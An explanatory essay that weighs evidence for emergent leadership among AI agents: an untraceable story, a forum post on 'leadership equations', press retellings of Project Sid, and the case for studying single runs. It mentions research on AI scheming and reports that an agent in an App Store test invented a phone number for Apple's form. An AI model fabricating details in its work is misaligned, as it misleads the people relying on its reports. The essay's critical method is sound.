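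In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) raise similar worries about research into whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals of their own. They compare it with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master language, which they think attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Counting all the runs guards against relying on anecdotes, and asking for a measure guards against overattributing human traits. For theory, it would help if researchers wrote down what they would accept as leadership before they opened the logs.

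### Four models left alone

According to one story, four models left alone together formed a status hierarchy by the second day. This story is hard to trace to any published experiment. Without an original source, readers can't check the prompts or count the runs, so the claim fails all seven questions.

The AI Village also began with four agents, but they were not left alone, since viewers could post in their chat. That is a reason not to assume the story is about them.

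Even if the claim were entirely true, one group of four agents keeping the same leader for two days would be weak evidence of emergent leadership, because it could easily happen by chance. The agents will nearly always differ in how many messages they write or how often others mention them, so an observer can rank them on any day. If the ranking were random each day, the same agent would come top on both of the first two days one time in four, and the whole ranking would repeat one time in 24.

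Results from five separate groups of four agents would be more convincing. If rankings were random, the chance that the top agent on the first day would also be top on the second in all five groups would be (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. But such a result could still mean only that some models always write more than others. "Status" should mean that the others give way to an agent, and showing this requires a record of who changed plans after whose message.

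### The leadership equations

The second account, a forum post titled *Emergent Leadership and Frame Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (Claude Opus 4.6)*, describes more than 1,000 simulated social games run with that model and proposes a set of "AI Leadership Equations". Its most striking result is that leadership collapsed in 95% of cases after a "consistency violation", presumably the leader contradicting itself, but in only 10% after a factual error.

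The forum's moderators rejected the post, citing a ban on work that a language model wrote or edited. They added in their notice that when new users mostly link to papers, the papers have usually been crackpot material or AI-generated speculation. A copy on a mirror site has the same findings without the notice, so readers who arrive there from a search engine won't see that the post was rejected. The moderators didn't assess the experiments in their notice, so the rejection doesn't show that the findings are false. But the copy's presence on a well-known forum's mirror doesn't show that anyone checked them.

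The post doesn't say how many games are behind each finding, so the total number of games is less reassuring than it looks. If the 95% and 10% rates each came from 20 games, leadership collapsed in 19 games of one kind and two of the other. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 75% to 100% and 1% to 32%, which are far enough apart that luck would be an unlikely explanation even with so few games. The post also reports that groups with a "triadic" form of government were the most stable, at 87.5%. That could be as few as seven games out of eight, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%.

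A more serious problem is that the post doesn't define "collapse", so it's unclear what the percentages measure. The word could mean that the other agents stopped carrying out the leader's orders, that they criticised it, or that a language model judged the leadership to be over. The claim that influence protects a leader has a similar weakness. If the author measured leadership by influence, influential agents keep their leadership almost by definition.

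The difference between 95% and 10% could also have a simpler explanation. When a leader contradicts itself, both statements are in the conversation, where every agent can compare them, but the other agents may never notice a factual error. The difference would then come from how easily agents notice each kind of mistake rather than how willing they are to forgive it. The author could test this by using only factual errors that the same model reliably catches when prompted to check the facts.

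The equations should be tested differently, by using them to predict the results of new games, preferably with another model, before the games are played. A good fit to past games tells us little, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers will fit almost any set of them.

The post links to a full paper on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers can deposit their work without review. A reader should judge the paper rather than the post, and check it for the prompts, the number of games in each condition and a definition of collapse before quoting the 95%.

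### Project Sid in the press

The press stories about Project Sid are easier to check because Altera later published a technical report. In early September 2024, Dataconomy (2024) reproduced the launch message in which Altera's founder, Robert Yang, promised more than 1,000 agents with "emergent economy, culture, religion, and government". The technical report came out more than seven weeks later, and until then journalists' main sources were the company's own posts, videos and interviews.

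Reports about the agents' money show how a claim can sound more certain as people repeat it. CryptoSlate reported that Altera claimed the agents had set up a market economy with gems as currency. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* repeats the gem currency as fact and adds "crooked priests" who bribed the other townsfolk. According to that article, the researchers wanted to see what the agents would do "if left to their own devices".

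The technical report, *Project Sid*, describes no gem currency and no bribes, and its only priests are the ones the researchers put there. The agents may have used gems as money in some demonstration, but without the prompts nobody can tell whether they came up with the idea themselves. It would not have taken much invention, because Minecraft's computer-controlled villagers already trade in emeralds, and one resident's prompt in the tax experiment included the line "You can buy materials from the Merchant."

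The number of agents also changed in the retelling. The figure in the headlines comes from runs with more than 1,000 agents, which the researchers set aside because the Minecraft server was overloaded and agents sometimes stopped responding. They instead analysed culture and religion in a single run with 500 agents.

TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* came out after the technical report and is more accurate. It mentions that a small group of priests seeded the religion, but only after saying that the agents "suddenly found religion". It says outgoing and introverted personalities emerged, although the researchers had given each agent a distinct personality at the start. It also says groups for and against taxes argued with each other before the vote. No run had influencers on both sides, so the article seems to have merged separate runs into one debate.

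Even the technical report needs careful reading when it describes agents in human terms such as "convert". The researchers identified converts by keywords, so an agent that said it was tired of hearing about the Spaghetti Monster would count as a convert. Agents could move up the scale of conversion but not down, so the number of converts could never fall. The religion's steady growth is therefore partly a result of how the researchers counted.

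Altera's *What is Project Sid?* describes a scenario in which a queen gives tasks to managers, who pass them on to workers, to illustrate how one communication failure can spread. Someone who saw a demonstration of this could truthfully report that the agents had a ruler and a chain of command, but the hierarchy was part of the scenario.

Interviews are still useful if readers know that they are interviews. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* is presented as a conversation with Yang after a conference talk, so it is a good source for what Yang thinks happened. One Giant Leap's *AI villages are weird* warns that the vivid accounts of currency and religion come from interviews and demonstrations, not peer-reviewed evidence. It also mentions that Smallville's Valentine's Day party, which Tom's Guide calls "impromptu", began with a prompt.

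The table applies the seven questions to the three accounts, with a separate column for Project Sid's technical report.

| Question | Four models left alone | Post on 1,000 games | Project Sid in the press | *Project Sid*, technical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Unknown | Over 1,000 in total, none given per finding | Mostly missing | Four per tax condition, one for religion |
| How the case was chosen | Unknown | Not explained | Launch claims and demonstrations | Largest run that the server could handle well |
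| Prompts | None | Not in the post | None | Examples in the appendix |
| Logs | None | Not in the post | None | Short examples |
| Words compared with actions | No | Unclear | No | Yes for taxes, no for religion |
| Rival explanation tested | No | Not in the post | No | Yes for taxes, with a frozen constitution |
| Human words measured | "Status" undefined | "Collapse" undefined | "Crooked" undefined | "Convert" means using certain words |

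### The case for studying single runs

Anecdotes are still useful. One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. For example, a single run with a complete log could refute the claim that agents never follow a peer unless a person tells them to. Anecdotes also suggest what to test. A researcher who hadn't read about an agent that led one group and then directed nobody in another might not think to move a leader between teams.

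Some projects are also too expensive to repeat often. Kapoor and colleagues make this part of a general argument for what they call open-world evaluations, which are long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, that researchers run a few times and study closely. The AI Village is one of their examples. (One of the paper's authors works at AI Digest, which runs the Village.)

Their argument starts from the weaknesses of benchmarks, the large sets of automatically graded tasks that researchers normally use to compare models. A task precise enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough for a developer to train a model on, so a high score may exaggerate what the model can do elsewhere. A low score can also mislead, because an agent may fail when a website tests whether it is human, even if it could have done the rest of the job.

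Researchers need a large sample to estimate how well an agent does on average. But a government or company that wants early warning of a new ability needs to know the best an agent can do under favourable conditions, and one success can show that. So it makes sense to spend a limited budget on a few long attempts, let people clear away irrelevant obstacles, and read the logs. Kapoor and colleagues mention an experiment that spent about $20,000 on having agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Repeating it thirty times would cost about $600,000.

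They tried the method by having an agent create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, and checking on Apple's decision cost about $975. The agent needed avoidable help from a person once, when it couldn't find a password it already had. The logs also showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

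Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success doesn't show how reliable an agent is, and that a few runs can't rank models, because results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents. They add that people reading the logs can miss important behaviour. They found that almost every published evaluation of this kind lacked at least one basic element, such as a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions or public logs. They recommend providing all of these, reporting the cost, doing a trial run first and monitoring the main run automatically. Public logs let other people check the claims about a run, though not repeat it exactly.

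The argument seems to work for the claim that an agent can become a leader without being appointed, but leadership is harder to establish than a finished app. Anyone can check the App Store for the app, but there is no equally quick way to check whether other agents followed an order.

Human help is also riskier in a study of leadership than in a test of ability. An agent still deserves credit for the app if a person restarts a crashed program, but a person who tells a group of agents to work together on one agent's idea may have created the leader. Kapoor and colleagues also told their agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that success demonstrates an ability whether or not the agent knows about the test. They acknowledge that this knowledge is a bigger problem when researchers study how an agent chooses to behave. A study of leadership is one of these cases, because most current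 models can write an order, and the question is whether they do so and whether others follow.

A single case is also very weak evidence of how often leaders emerge. If researchers decide in advance to run one team and a leader emerges, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 2.5% to 100%. If they picked the run because it had a leader, they can't estimate the rate without knowing how many runs they passed over.

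### How much to claim

A claim should be no stronger than the evidence readers can check. This table gives the strongest wording each kind of evidence supports, provided nobody planted the leader.

| Evidence | Strongest reasonable claim |
|---|---|
| A story with no traceable original | None, though it may be worth testing |
| An interview, a demonstration or a retelling | The developers report that an agent led |
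| Selected excerpts from one run | An agent gave orders, and others may have followed |
| One run with its prompts and full logs, and orders matched to actions | An agent can come to lead in a setup like this |
| Many runs, all counted by a rule chosen in advance | Leaders emerge about this often with these models and tasks |
| Runs in which researchers randomly vary one feature | This feature makes a leader more or less likely in this setup |
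| The same result from several research groups, with different models and tasks | AI agents generally behave this way |

A thousand games with unpublished prompts may support a weaker claim than one game that outsiders can examine from start to finish, because the same planted role could be in all thousand. Taken alone, the post about leadership equations shows only that its author reports a large difference between two kinds of mistake. If the paper includes the prompts, the counts for each condition and a definition of collapse that other people can apply, and if the author assigned the mistakes at random, it could support a claim that self-contradiction makes a leader lose its followers in those games. A claim about AI agents in general would still require games with other models.
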